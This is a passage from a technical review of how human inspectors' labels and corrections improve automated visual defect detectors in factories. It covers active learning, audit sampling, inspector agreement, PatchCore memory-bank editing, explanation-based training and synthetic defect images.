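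Uncertainty also doesn't measure how common a case is. In *VILOD*, a thesis about an image-labelling tool, Holm (2025) notes that uncertainty-based selection can pick redundant images, leave parts of the dataset uncovered and react too strongly to outliers. For example, a blurred photograph may have the highest entropy, but labelling it may not improve the model. Selecting for representativeness favours parts that resemble many others, while selecting for diversity favours parts that differ from each other and from those already labelled. To combine these criteria with uncertainty, a program can take the 200 most uncertain images, group them by appearance and ask the inspector to label the most typical image from each group. Other methods estimate how much each label would change the model, but this often takes a lot of computation.

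### Stored images and live streams

With a stored pool, the program scores all the unlabelled images and sends the top few to a worker. Engineers then retrain the model and repeat the cycle. With a live stream, the program receives images one at a time and must decide immediately whether to send each one to a worker, based only on the images so far. It therefore needs a threshold, such as sending any image with a higher uncertainty score than three-quarters of those before it. Referral always uses a stream because the part is waiting for a decision. For training, a plant that stores its images can choose from them overnight.

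The choice made little difference at Philips. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) used 3,518 labelled images of shaver logos. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random example of a class above a random example from the other classes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model, a small neural network retrained as a whole, averaged 0.9792 with images selected from a stream and 0.9789 with images selected from a pool. The committee reached 0.970.

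The additional labels did not significantly improve any of the models. The researchers had already trained the models on about 2,800 labelled images and had only about 350 more to add, so there was little left to learn. When Rožanec and colleagues later held back a larger share of the images, the neural network improved from 0.931 to 0.945 between the first and last quarters of the queries. Across the five types of model, however, random selection did almost as well as selection by uncertainty. Active learning is more likely to help early on, or after a product change, than when a model already has thousands of examples.

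The best Philips model that updated itself after each new label had an AUC at least 0.16 below the 0.9792 reached by another model. This gap comes from how the models learned and should not count against selecting images from a stream, since the higher-scoring model also received its images in a stream.

In *Streaming Machine Learning and Online Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2021) tested these self-updating models, requesting a label only when uncertainty exceeded 0.55. For the best model, this reduced the AUC from 0.827 to 0.819 and the number of labels by almost 15% on average. The average is misleading because a few runs saved up to 69% of labels, while half of all runs saved about 2% or less. A plant should therefore check how much the savings vary before promising inspectors less work. Another model skipped about 35% of the labels,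 but its AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.692.

### FuDU

*FuDU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, developed for photographs of nuclear fuel rods, that combines uncertainty with novelty. The program measures novelty as the distance from each photograph to the nearest of a set of typical normal and defective images. This distance is large when the photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The program also calculates how uncertain the detector is about the type and position of each marked defect. Rules written with inspection experts turn these two values into a probability of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% that the program sends the photograph for labelling. The probability is 100% if either value is very high.

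The researchers trained a detector on 1,000 labelled images and then fed it 2,000 more in four batches, retraining it after each. They tested it on another 1,000. Their main measure was mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well a detector finds, locates and classifies defects.

| Selection method | Images labelled | Defective images among those labelled, as a share of all defective images | mAP after four batches |
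|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.0% | 16.6% | 85.3% |
| Confidence only | 13.5% | 63.4% | 88.7% |
| Disagreement among three models | 14.5% | 72.5% | 89.9% |
| FuDU | 15.4% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| All images | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |

With 15.4% of the labels, FuDU came within half a point of the result from labelling everything. Wang and colleagues report a recall of 99.3%, which seems to be the share of defective images that FuDU selected for labelling, not the share of defects that the detector found. Random selection of 16% of the images scored 16.6% on the same measure, and labelling everything scored 100%. By this reading, FuDU requested labels for about 308 images, 293 of which showed a defect, and missed two of the 295 defective images.

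The saving came from skipping normal images, so it depends on how common defects are. In a second test, on solar cells, 40% of the images showed defects and FuDU requested labels for 45% of all images. The saving also depends on the number of typical images used. With 10 typical images instead of 50, FuDU requested 40.5% of the labels for the fuel rods. With 100, it requested 9.8%, but the final mAP fell to 90.4%. A plant with one defect in a thousand parts would need to repeat the test at its own defect rate.

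Instead of asking workers during the selection, the Philips and FuDU experiments used images that already had labels, which the researchers hid and revealed when the program requested them. Rožanec and colleagues say they assumed an ideal human labeller. Such tests make it easy to compare selection rules, but they leave out mistakes, disagreement, tiredness and the time an inspector needs to answer. A plant can therefore expect somewhat worse results.

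### Confident errors that nobody queries

If the model confidently passes a scratched part, neither the cost rule nor the uncertainty rule selects it for labelling. Nobody labels the scratch, so the next version of the model is likely to miss it too. Trajkova and colleagues warn that active learning can leave such defects out of the labelled data. Wang and colleagues found that, on 500 of the fuel rod images, selecting by confidence collected many false alarms but not the missed defects.

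The remedy is an audit sample, in which inspectors check a random selection of the automatically passed parts, whatever their scores. These parts should go into the same queue as the referred parts, with the scores hidden, so that inspectors do not assume they are good. Labels from parts chosen for uncertainty cannot replace this sample, because those parts are mostly difficult ones, and accuracy or calibration measured on them would not apply to the line as a whole.

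The number of defects found in the audit should be close to the sum of the model's probabilities. Suppose inspectors check 50 passed parts a day for 30 days and the average probability is 0.1%. They should find one or two defects among the 1,500 parts. They would find six or more by chance less than 1% of the time, so if they do, the plant should stop trusting the low scores and look at what the missed parts have in common. Customer returns of parts that the model gave low scores are another warning. Selecting images that lie far from the training data can catch some of these errors sooner, but only if the model's features distinguish the missed parts from that data.

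### Near-duplicates

A reflection from a new lamp may lead to uncertain scores for hundreds of hoods in one afternoon. If the program selects the 50 most uncertain images, they could all show the same reflection, and the inspector would answer the same question 50 times. An engineer can spot this by viewing each batch as thumbnails. Another sign is that performance on a fixed test set stops improving though inspectors keep supplying labels.

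Grouping the images by appearance and taking a few from each group prevents most of the repetition. *Efficient Semi-Automated Material Microstructure Analysis Using Deep Learning* (Navaratna, Thawari and colleagues, 2026) compares this diverse selection with manual selection and with selection by uncertainty, measured using ten models. The researchers used microscope images of 3D-printed metal and added four images in each of six rounds. An expert corrected the current model's defect outlines. With diverse selection, the F1 score averaged over defects and background rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The other two methods did worse throughout.

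Annotation time fell by about 65%, but much of the reduction probably came from correcting outlines instead of drawing them from scratch. The study was small, with 67 images for training and 30 for testing. Selecting for diversity can work poorly when defects are rare. In the fuel rod experiment, a method that combined diversity with uncertainty did no better than random selection (85.1% mAP), and only about 16% of the images it chose showed defects. A plant should first narrow the choice to uncertain or unusual images and then choose a varied set of those to show workers.

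### Parts on which inspectors disagree

Some parts, such as a shaver cap with a faint flow line, score near 50% because they really are borderline. Uncertainty-based selection keeps sending these parts to inspectors, but each new label depends on who is on shift, so retraining on the labels cannot settle how to classify such parts. Inspectors may disagree only about a detail. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) notes that experts may agree that a defect is present and where it is, but draw its edge differently. This matters if the plant rejects parts by defect size, and much less if it rejects any part with a visible scratch.

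To find out, two inspectors should label the same sample of queried parts independently. Simple agreement is too generous a measure because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of parts on which the inspectors agree, and p_e is the share expected if they labelled at random but kept their usual rejection rates. If each rejects 40% of the parts, they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.375, little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The plant should compare this kappa with the kappa for randomly chosen parts, and have one inspector relabel some parts a week later to see whether individuals repeat their own earlier labels.

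If agreement is low only on the queried parts, the quality engineer should settle the standard with reference photographs or a measurable limit before anyone labels more of them. Inspectors also need a "borderline" button, and the system should store both labels when two inspectors disagree. After a disagreement about a type of mark, the program should stop selecting such marks for labelling until the standard is clear. It must still refer the parts to a person, because someone has to decide what happens to each one. These parts may need to go to a senior inspector or a physical test, since the usual reviewer's error rate on them is too high.

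### Too many questions

A cautious threshold can leave people reviewing nearly every case. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects and automates a decision only if its confidence is at least 0.90. In the test, it referred 87.78% of the images for review, about 237 of 270, including both that the model had misclassified. Both seem to have been among the 14 images with a confidence below 0.60, so a lower threshold would have caught them with far fewer reviews. Two errors are too few to justify choosing 0.60, but the result shows why a plant should calibrate its confidence scores and count the reviews a threshold would require before setting it.

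On a shift that produces 5,000 parts, referring 6% of them to an inspector at five seconds each takes 25 minutes, while referring 88% takes more than six hours. Inspectors tire, so the last answers in a long queue are likely to be the least reliable. Those answers also do the most lasting damage if they go into the training data.

The plant should put referrals first and set a daily limit on training questions, which can wait. If there are still too many referrals, it can raise the review cost in the rule to reflect the delay and the additional errors. This narrows the range of cases referred but lets more defects through, so the quality manager should make that decision openly, because otherwise inspectors will make it themselves by hurrying. Short breaks and a change of task may help inspectors keep looking carefully, and the plant can use STAR's planted synthetic images to check whether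 they are.

When inspectors are overloaded, the log shows them answering faster and agreeing with the model more often towards the end of a shift, while their accuracy on parts with known labels falls. Tiredness does not change the model's scores, so a sudden rise in referrals has a different cause. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) treats an abrupt change in the share of flagged material as a sign that the model needs investigating, because new yarn lots, dye batches or patterns can change what normal carpet looks like. When referrals rise suddenly, the plant should find out what has changed on the line before asking inspectors to work through the longer queue.

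## Turning a correction into a change in the model

Someone has to change the detector to stop the next white hood at Silverline from setting off the same false alarm, and there are four ways to do this.

| Route | When it takes effect | Which later parts it affects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Immediately | Every part the model scores | Faint defects of all kinds pass along with the false alarms |
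| Retraining on new labels | After training, testing and approval | Possibly every part | Wrong labels, or worse results on older variants |
| Editing the stored examples | Within about a minute | Parts that resemble the added example | Defects that resemble it also pass |
| Correcting the explanation | After the next retraining | Parts on which the model used the wrong evidence | The heatmap improves but the decisions do not |

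### Moving the threshold

A threshold is a single number, so an engineer can change or restore it in seconds. But raising the alarm threshold until white hoods pass also lets through any scratch that scores no higher than the icons, whatever the hood's colour. If the model gives harmless icons higher scores than real scratches, no threshold can separate them. Setting a separate threshold for each variant limits the additional missed scratches to the variant whose threshold was raised.

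In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak show how a program can use experts' answers to adjust a threshold without letting too many bad cases through. They designed the method for inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, such as a brain scan showing an unfamiliar disease. In factory inspection, each part would get a score that is higher the more it resembles good parts. Parts scoring above the threshold λ would pass automatically, and an expert would check the rest, along with a random share p of the passed parts as an audit sample.

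Each defect found in that random check counts 1/p times, because it stands for others that nobody looked at. Suppose experts find 95 defects among the referred parts and one in a 10% sample of the passed parts. That one counts as ten, so the estimated miss rate is 10/105, or about 9.5%. The program then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate m̂, plus a safety margin ψ, within the permitted rate α:

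$$\lambda_t=\min\{\lambda:\ \hat m(\lambda)+\psi\le\alpha\}\qquad \psi=\sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\Big[2\ln\ln\frac{3cN}{2}+\ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\Big]}$$

N is the number of confirmed defects, L is the number of thresholds to choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor c is 1 when experts check everything and grows as more of the defects come from random checks.

The guarantee requires a lot of checking when defects are rare. With 100 possible thresholds, a permitted miss rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, the margin alone stays above 5% until experts have confirmed about 15,500 defects. Until then they have to check every part, which means about 1.5 million parts at a 1% defect rate. The margin is wide because it has to hold for every threshold at every moment. A plant that picks one threshold in advance and tests it once needs far fewer known defects. If that threshold catches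 every one of 60 known defects, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

The guarantee also assumes that the mix of defects stays the same and that the experts are right. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), adjusts the scoring as well as the threshold, but leaves mistaken feedback to later work.

### Retraining on new labels

Retraining can teach a model things that changing a threshold cannot, such as how to detect a type of defect it has always missed. Engineers add the corrected labels to the training data, train a new version, compare it with the old one and install it. One white hood among several thousand training images changes the model very little, so they usually collect corrections before retraining. Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* that engineers can also include a valuable example several times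 or remove a harmful one.

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* describes a tool that collects such labels during ordinary inspection at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes specialised parts in small numbers. Inspectors used to view images in one program and enter their decisions in a spreadsheet, and did not record where the defect was. In the new tool, a heatmap shows suspect areas and a second model proposes an outline for each. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the outline and makes the final decision on the part. Finished inspections become training data. The tool was still in early operational testing, and the team had not yet measured whether it made inspection faster or more consistent.

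The team also checked its existing data for doubtful labels. It ran 19 anomaly detectors on the "good" images they had learned from, and set aside every image that at least six of them flagged. Training without those images improved some detectors and worsened others. PatchCore's F1 score, averaged over good and defective parts, rose from 0.500 to 0.764 on one group of images and fell from 0.820 to 0.723 on another. A detector called CFlow fell from 0.721 to 0.309 on the second group. The individual figures are rough because the test sets had only about 50 images each, but the results support the team's advice to have experts review flagged images before removing any. Similarly, if several models' predictions contradict a worker's correction, a second person should look at the part, because an unusual good part may be a valuable training example.

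New operating conditions are a common reason for such corrections. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) traces most false alarms in an electricity production monitoring system to conditions that were new to the model. Later rounds of retraining use the experts' feedback.

### Editing a stored set of examples

Some detectors store information about good parts in a list that a program can edit directly. The best-known example is PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). A network trained on everyday photographs turns each small area, or patch, of an image into a list of numbers. PatchCore stores patches from good parts in a memory bank and thins them to a subset that still covers their variety. In the version that Abbas and colleagues used, an image has 28 × 28 = 784 patches of 1,536 numbers each, and the bank keeps 1% of all training patches.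 For toothbrushes, with 60 training images, that left 470 patches.

To score a new part, the program finds the distance from each of its patches to the nearest patch in the bank. The largest of these distances is the part's score, as *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) sets out:

$$s(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\ \min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert$$

P(x) is the set of patches in image x, and M is the bank. The detector flags the part if s(x) reaches the threshold. Abbas and colleagues used the average distance to the nine nearest stored patches instead of the distance to the single nearest one, so that one odd patch in the bank has less effect on the score.

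A false alarm usually means that the bank has no example of some harmless feature. The cure is to add the patches of the wrongly flagged part:

$$M_{\text{new}}=M\cup P(x)$$

Suppose each part has one patch described by one number, and the score is the distance to the nearest stored number. The bank holds 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the threshold is 0.5, so the detector passes parts between 0.5 and 1.9. It flags a good part at 2.1, which is 0.7 from the nearest stored number. The inspector reports a false alarm, and the program adds 2.1 to the bank.

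| Later part | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part at 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Now passes |
| Defect at 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Still flagged |
| Defect at 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Now passes |

The correction was right, but the detector now misses a defect at 2.4 that it used to catch, because everything up to 2.6 counts as normal. Raising the threshold to 0.75 instead would also have cleared the good parts at 2.0 and 2.1 while still flagging that defect. But it would have missed a defect at 0.4, on the other side of the bank, which the edited bank still catches. Editing the bank limits the risk of missed defects to parts that resemble the corrected one.

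Most of the 784 patches in a wrongly flagged image look perfectly ordinary, and adding them all can upset decisions that were already right. Abbas and colleagues therefore use a novelty gate, which admits only patches that lie far enough from everything in the bank:

$$M_{\text{new}}=M\cup\{p\in P(x):\ \min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert>\tau_{\text{nov}}\}$$

They set τ_nov once, at the median distance between the original bank and the patches from good images set aside for review. If τ_nov is 0.3 in the example and the image of the good part also has a patch at 1.3, the program leaves that patch out because it is only 0.1 from a stored value, but still adds the patch at 2.1. The gate does nothing about the defect at 2.4 because it compares new patches only with stored good ones.

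### What the corrections achieved

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 images covering 15 products and materials. They used 70% of each test set for corrections and measured the AUC on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 random splits.

The most useful result for a plant concerns a new line with only ten good samples. The bank then started with just 78 patches, and the researchers used the novelty gate and allowed up to 90 corrections.

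| Product | AUC with ten good images | After corrections | Full training set, no corrections | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 38 |

Corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. Among the 11 categories with a meaningful gap between the small bank and the fully trained one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. On average, the corrected small bank still performed worse than the fully trained one. The abstract's claim that ten samples plus corrections "outperform hundreds of samples without them" is true of only four categories, and in two of those the difference is negligible. A plant could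 use this method to start inspecting toothbrushes, but not screws or capsules.

Banks built from a full training set had less room to improve. With the gate, four categories improved by 0.05 to 0.10 and only one, a metal grid, became significantly worse, compared with four that became significantly worse without it. The gate reduces the improvement where the bank has real gaps (toothbrushes reached 0.927 with it and 0.972 without), but that seems acceptable for a system that workers will correct every day.

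Choosing images at random worked as well as choosing those closest to the threshold, which differs from much of active learning. Abbas and colleagues plausibly suggest that the order hardly mattered because each added patch can change the score of any image and most sessions went on until no errors remained. Order could still matter to an inspector with time for only five corrections. On metal nuts, choosing by uncertainty reached the best result after four corrections, compared with nine at random.

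The method did almost nothing for missed defects. The program found the most unusual patch in a missed defect and removed the five stored patches nearest to it. When the researchers applied only these corrections to toothbrushes, the AUC fell from 0.826 to 0.814.

The one-dimensional example shows why removal is difficult. A defect at 1.6 passes because it is only 0.2 from the stored 1.4. Deleting 1.4 is not enough, because 1.2 is still within 0.5. Deleting both flags the defect, but also flags every good part from 1.5 upwards. In a small trial, targeting the removals at the patches that determined the score lowered the AUC from 0.81 to about 0.55. A second bank of known defects also failed. A plant that uses this method therefore needs to retrain the detector or use a separate defect classifier for defects that the detector misses.

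These tests replaced the inspector with a simulated expert, which always gave the correct label from the data set and saw only images that the detector had got wrong. Real inspectors already check alarms as part of their work, so they would find the false ones, but they would also have to check all the true ones. They also make mistakes, so Abbas and colleagues describe the results as an upper limit.

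AUC also does not measure how many false alarms will remain. The researchers reset the threshold after every correction so that 90% of the good images in the review set scored below it. Images whose patches are already in the bank get unusually low scores, which reduces this threshold. A plant should set its threshold using images of good parts that it has never added to the bank, then count false alarms and missed defects at that threshold.

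### Correcting the explanation

Sometimes a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. If most of the defective parts in the training images sat in a worn fixture, the model may have learned to recognise the fixture. Confirming its answers will not fix this, because the labels are already correct. In explanatory interactive learning, the worker marks the region that should not matter, and engineers use the mark in training.

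Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty for models that rely on regions an expert has marked as irrelevant. Training normally minimises the error in the model's answers. The penalty adds a second term:

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_i\big(a_i(x)\,e_i(x)\big)^2$$

Here e_i(x) is the influence of region i on the model's output for image x. The mark a_i(x) is 1 if the worker called the region irrelevant and 0 otherwise, D is the number of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (not the threshold λ above). If the worker marks the fixture as irrelevant and its influence is 0.6, the penalty for that image is 0.36. If training lowers the influence to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01. With λ = 1, that change lowers the total loss as long as the error in the answer rises by less than 0.35.

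The alternative is to add counterexamples. A program copies the image, replaces the fixture with a different one or with random pixels, and keeps the label. From these copies, the model learns that the fixture does not predict the label. CAIPI, a system that Teso and Kersting published in 2019, uses this approach. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists it among systems that let users correct labels and respond to wrong explanations. Counterexamples work with any type of model because they change only the training data.

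Neither technique suits the white hoods. If the operator marked the control panel as irrelevant, the model would learn to overlook real scratches there too. The right way to teach the model that an icon is harmless is to give it a set of white hoods labelled "good". Marking regions as irrelevant works best for things that can never be defective, such as a fixture, the conveyor belt or a date printed in the corner of the picture.

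#### Whether it changes decisions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether such training changes a model's behaviour or only its heatmaps. They placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading clue: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. In training, the clue matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the images. In the main test, the clue was random, so models that relied on it did badly.

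Penalising influence outside the clothes increased the average share of the heatmap on them by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on pictures with everything but the clothes removed improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best against the square and the background. The tint was harder to deal with because it also covered the clothes. The gains are modest and come from artificial images, but they suggest that changing the training images works better than penalising the explanation.

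*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports more favourable results. It also describes heatmaps as a poor guide to a model's behaviour, so it uses extra test sets built to follow the same classification rule as the training data. Models trained with explanations nearly always did best on them. A plant can run a similar test by photographing good and defective parts in both the worn fixture and a new one. If the correction worked, changing the fixture should no longer change the score much, whatever the heatmap looks like.

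People can correct a model's explanations reasonably well, at least in an easy task. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had 713 online participants review boxes that a model had supposedly drawn around blurred faces, with six seconds to confirm or move each one. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether they saw the model's mistakes early or late. However, the model was fictitious, so the corrections did not train anything. Finding a face also does not require the special knowledge needed to decide which part of a vibration signal is irrelevant.

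#### Industrial uses

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the penalty to sensor data from a real high-speed press. The model has to recognise faulty production, but it can rely on parts of the signal that vary with the number of strokes per minute instead of on signs of a fault. An expert can mark the misleading stretches of the signal or, if the misleading pattern is a constant hum, its frequency. One mark can often serve for many recordings. Kraus and colleagues report that the penalty steered models away from the marked evidence. They used marks supplied with the data, so it remains open whether press operators would mark the right places during a shift.

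*An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (2022) presents a demonstrator that explains its decisions with logical rules, which avoids the need for heatmap penalties. The screen shows the image, the defects found, the decision and the reasons for it, each with a tick box. The user unticks whatever is wrong, and the program can then update its knowledge base. An inspector may find it easier to reject a written rule than to judge a heatmap.

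The largest industrial effort was EXPLAIN, which ran from May 2022 to May 2025 under ITEA, a European software research programme. Its partners included ABB, the mining company Boliden, the electronics maker Prodrive and the Technical University of Darmstadt, where most of the work on the press data took place. Faubel and colleagues describe three points at which people at a plant can correct a model: during training, when they review its explanations before release, and in production, where feedback can trigger further training.

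In an example from a pulp mill, an analyst who knows the machines checks which vibration readings the model relies on. If the model gives a reading far too much weight, or none at all, the analyst and a machine-learning engineer fix the problem together. Mill operators later accept or reject the actions the model recommends. This division of work makes sense because an operator can tell that a recommendation is wrong without knowing which reading caused it.

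ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* reports that the project worked on eight industrial uses and that four prototypes reached at least level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means they had been demonstrated in realistic conditions. Viking Analytics sells a vibration-monitoring tool that came out of the project. Prodrive uses an inspection tool internally that lets non-experts set up automatic visual inspection. ITEA says this takes less time and money than before but gives no figures. It also does not report how many workers' corrections changed a model, or whether the changed models were better.

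### Guarding against wrong corrections

At a normal defect rate, some "false alarms" that workers report will be real defects. With the error rates from Zug and 1% of parts defective, the AI would flag about 17 good parts and 9 defective ones per 1,000. Workers with heatmaps would clear nearly all of the good ones and, on average, 0.7 of the defective ones. About one in 25 of their "false alarm" corrections would be wrong, so a new line that starts with 40 such corrections would probably teach the detector to accept at least one real defect.

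The novelty gate offers little protection against a wrong label, because it admits unfamiliar patches and those showing the defect are the least familiar in the image. One wrong label can add as many as 784 patches to the bank. That is about 7% of the total in a bank near the 12,000-patch limit set by Abbas and colleagues, but ten times the existing contents of a new bank of 78.

A second opinion greatly reduces this risk. If another inspector judged the same parts independently and had the same error rates, only about one in 300 corrections would be wrong. The real figure would be higher, because the same faint flaw can mislead both people. Requiring two people for every correction would be slow, so a plant can reserve the rule for changes that could do the most harm:

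- corrections to a bank or training set that is still small;
- a "good" label on a part with a very high anomaly score;
- any change to a threshold;
- marks that tell a model to disregard part of the product itself.

Before a change goes live, the program should run the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled images that nobody uses for corrections. Performance on the corrected images is misleading because the bank now contains patches from them. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, it went up even in the categories that became worse, every one of them. The fixed set should contain known defects of each type and good parts of each variant. The program can then list every defect that the old version caught and the new one passes. An inspector can review this list in minutes, and one serious defect on it is reason enough to hold the change back, even if average performance has improved.

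This check delays a correction that could otherwise take effect within a minute. In regulated industries, a plant may also have to revalidate the detector after editing its bank, just as it would after retraining. The plant can still decide immediately what to do with the current part and apply the day's corrections together after the check.

Each change needs a record of the image, the old and new labels, who made and who approved the correction, and the versions before and after. To undo a threshold change, engineers only need to restore the old number. To undo retraining, they can reinstall the previous version, but they must also remove the wrong label, or the error will return with the next training run.

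A memory bank is easier to repair if every patch carries the number of the correction that added it, but deleting the patches from a mistaken correction may not be enough. Suppose the 2.1 in the example came from a defect that someone had labelled "good", and the gate later rejected a good part at 2.2 for being too close to 2.1. Deleting 2.1 would then leave a gap where 2.2 should be. It is safer to restore the bank to its state before the mistake and reapply the later corrections in order.

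Some wrong corrections take longer to discover than others. If a worker labels a good part defective and engineers retrain on that label, similar good parts may start setting off alarms, and inspectors will notice within a shift or two. If a worker labels a defect "good", the mistake shows up only in the audit sample, final tests or customer returns. An engineer can then look up which stored patches made the missed defect look normal. If those patches came from a worker's correction, the record shows which label to change.

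## Using simulated parts and processes

A simulation can produce examples of defects that rarely occur on a good production line, and it lets people test decisions at little cost. However, its results are useful only if it resembles the plant in the ways that matter.

### Making rare defects for training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to detect generated images better and the generator to make them harder to detect. After thousands of rounds, engineers can use the generator to produce as many images as they need.

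Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection*, used GANs to add synthetic images to the 3,518 images of Philips shaver logos. They compared balancing the good and defective classes with generated images to balancing them by repeating real ones. They also removed three-quarters of the defective prints from the training data to see what would happen if defects became rarer. Each GAN took nearly two hours to train on one graphics card.

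| Training images | AUC, all real defects | AUC, a quarter of the real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.9894 | 0.9835 |
| Real images, some repeated | 0.9910 | 0.9850 |
| Real and GAN images | 0.9965 | 0.9898 |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of one good and one defective print, the model trained with GAN images would rank about 4 in the wrong order, compared with 11 for the model trained only on real images. When the model was trained on only a quarter of the real defects, adding GAN images restored its performance to about the level it had reached with all of them.

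The 2022 architecture paper describes the project's classification results with synthetic images as "nearly perfect", apparently referring to this experiment. The test images were probably all real, because the researchers divided the data into ten parts, tested on each in turn and made the synthetic images from the other nine. The paper does not state outright that the test images were all real.

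Even with a nearly perfect AUC, the model may not be able to sort shavers unaided. The paper gives no rates for missed defects or rejected good prints. When the same team calibrated its models on these logos, only about 4% of prints scored high enough for automatic labelling. The classifier also often confused good prints with interrupted ones, and Rožanec and colleagues suspect that some of the original labels were wrong. A GAN trained on mislabelled prints will produce more of them, so a plant should check the labels on its real prints before training one.

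Pasting is a simpler method. A program cuts a defect out of one photograph, places it on a photograph of a good part and uses neural style transfer to match the texture of the pasted pixels to the surroundings. Rožanec and colleagues cite a successful use of style transfer on manufactured parts. The engineer knows exactly where the defect is, so nobody has to outline it by hand. However, the detector may learn to recognise the seam around the patch instead of the defect. Engineers can test for this by pasting pieces of good surface in the same way and checking whether the detector flags them.

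Newer systems use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time and can produce a new image by starting from pure noise. Sapoutzoglou et al. (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, use a diffusion method called DualAnoDiff to make synthetic defects for training a classifier. In their design, each unit goes through a print check, an anomaly detector and this classifier, and a person reviews the uncertain cases. So far, they have done a preliminary evaluation of the synthetic defects and the classifier, but have not tested the full inspection sequence.

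All three methods can produce defects that could not occur, such as a scratch that continues across a gap between two parts. A person can catch the worst of these. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), an annotator browsed real defects, then saw each generated image beside its reference images and accepted or rejected it. The annotator aimed only to catch obvious failures and rejected few images. Experienced inspectors could do this job at a plant, but they can't see every difference that a detector might pick up, so the plant also has to test the trained detector on real defects.

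None of these methods can reliably produce a type of defect that nobody has photographed. For example, if a generator is trained only on doubled and interrupted logos, its images will not prepare a detector to recognize smudged ones.

### Keeping inspectors alert

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. An inspector with the higher miss rate would let through three of every ten defects.

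According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and become less willing to report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Breaks might help inspectors stay attentive, but they would not change how often an inspector expects to see a defect.

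Adding targets can change that expectation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. The T and the O each appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. In one condition, the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target, and circled it in red after the student answered. On the ordinary screens, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no increase in false alarms.

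The benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. When all the extra targets were one letter, students found no more of the other letter. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often, and did not inspect more letters overall. A factory that adds only doubled logos to its inspection queue should therefore not expect inspectors to find more interrupted logos.

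These two experiments also used far more extra targets than would be practical in a plant. The targets made up a quarter of the screens. On a shift of 5,000 parts, that share would add about 1,670 synthetic images and, at five seconds each, well over two hours of inspection. If 0.1% of the parts are defective, adding 97 synthetic defects would raise the defect rate an inspector sees to 2% and take eight minutes, but it is unknown whether so few would help.

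Other research gives reasons for caution. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A second inspector may therefore be the better choice for a safety-critical part. STAR's prototype could mix synthetic defects into the inspection queue, but its published results cover the defect hints, not whether the planted images kept inspectors alert.

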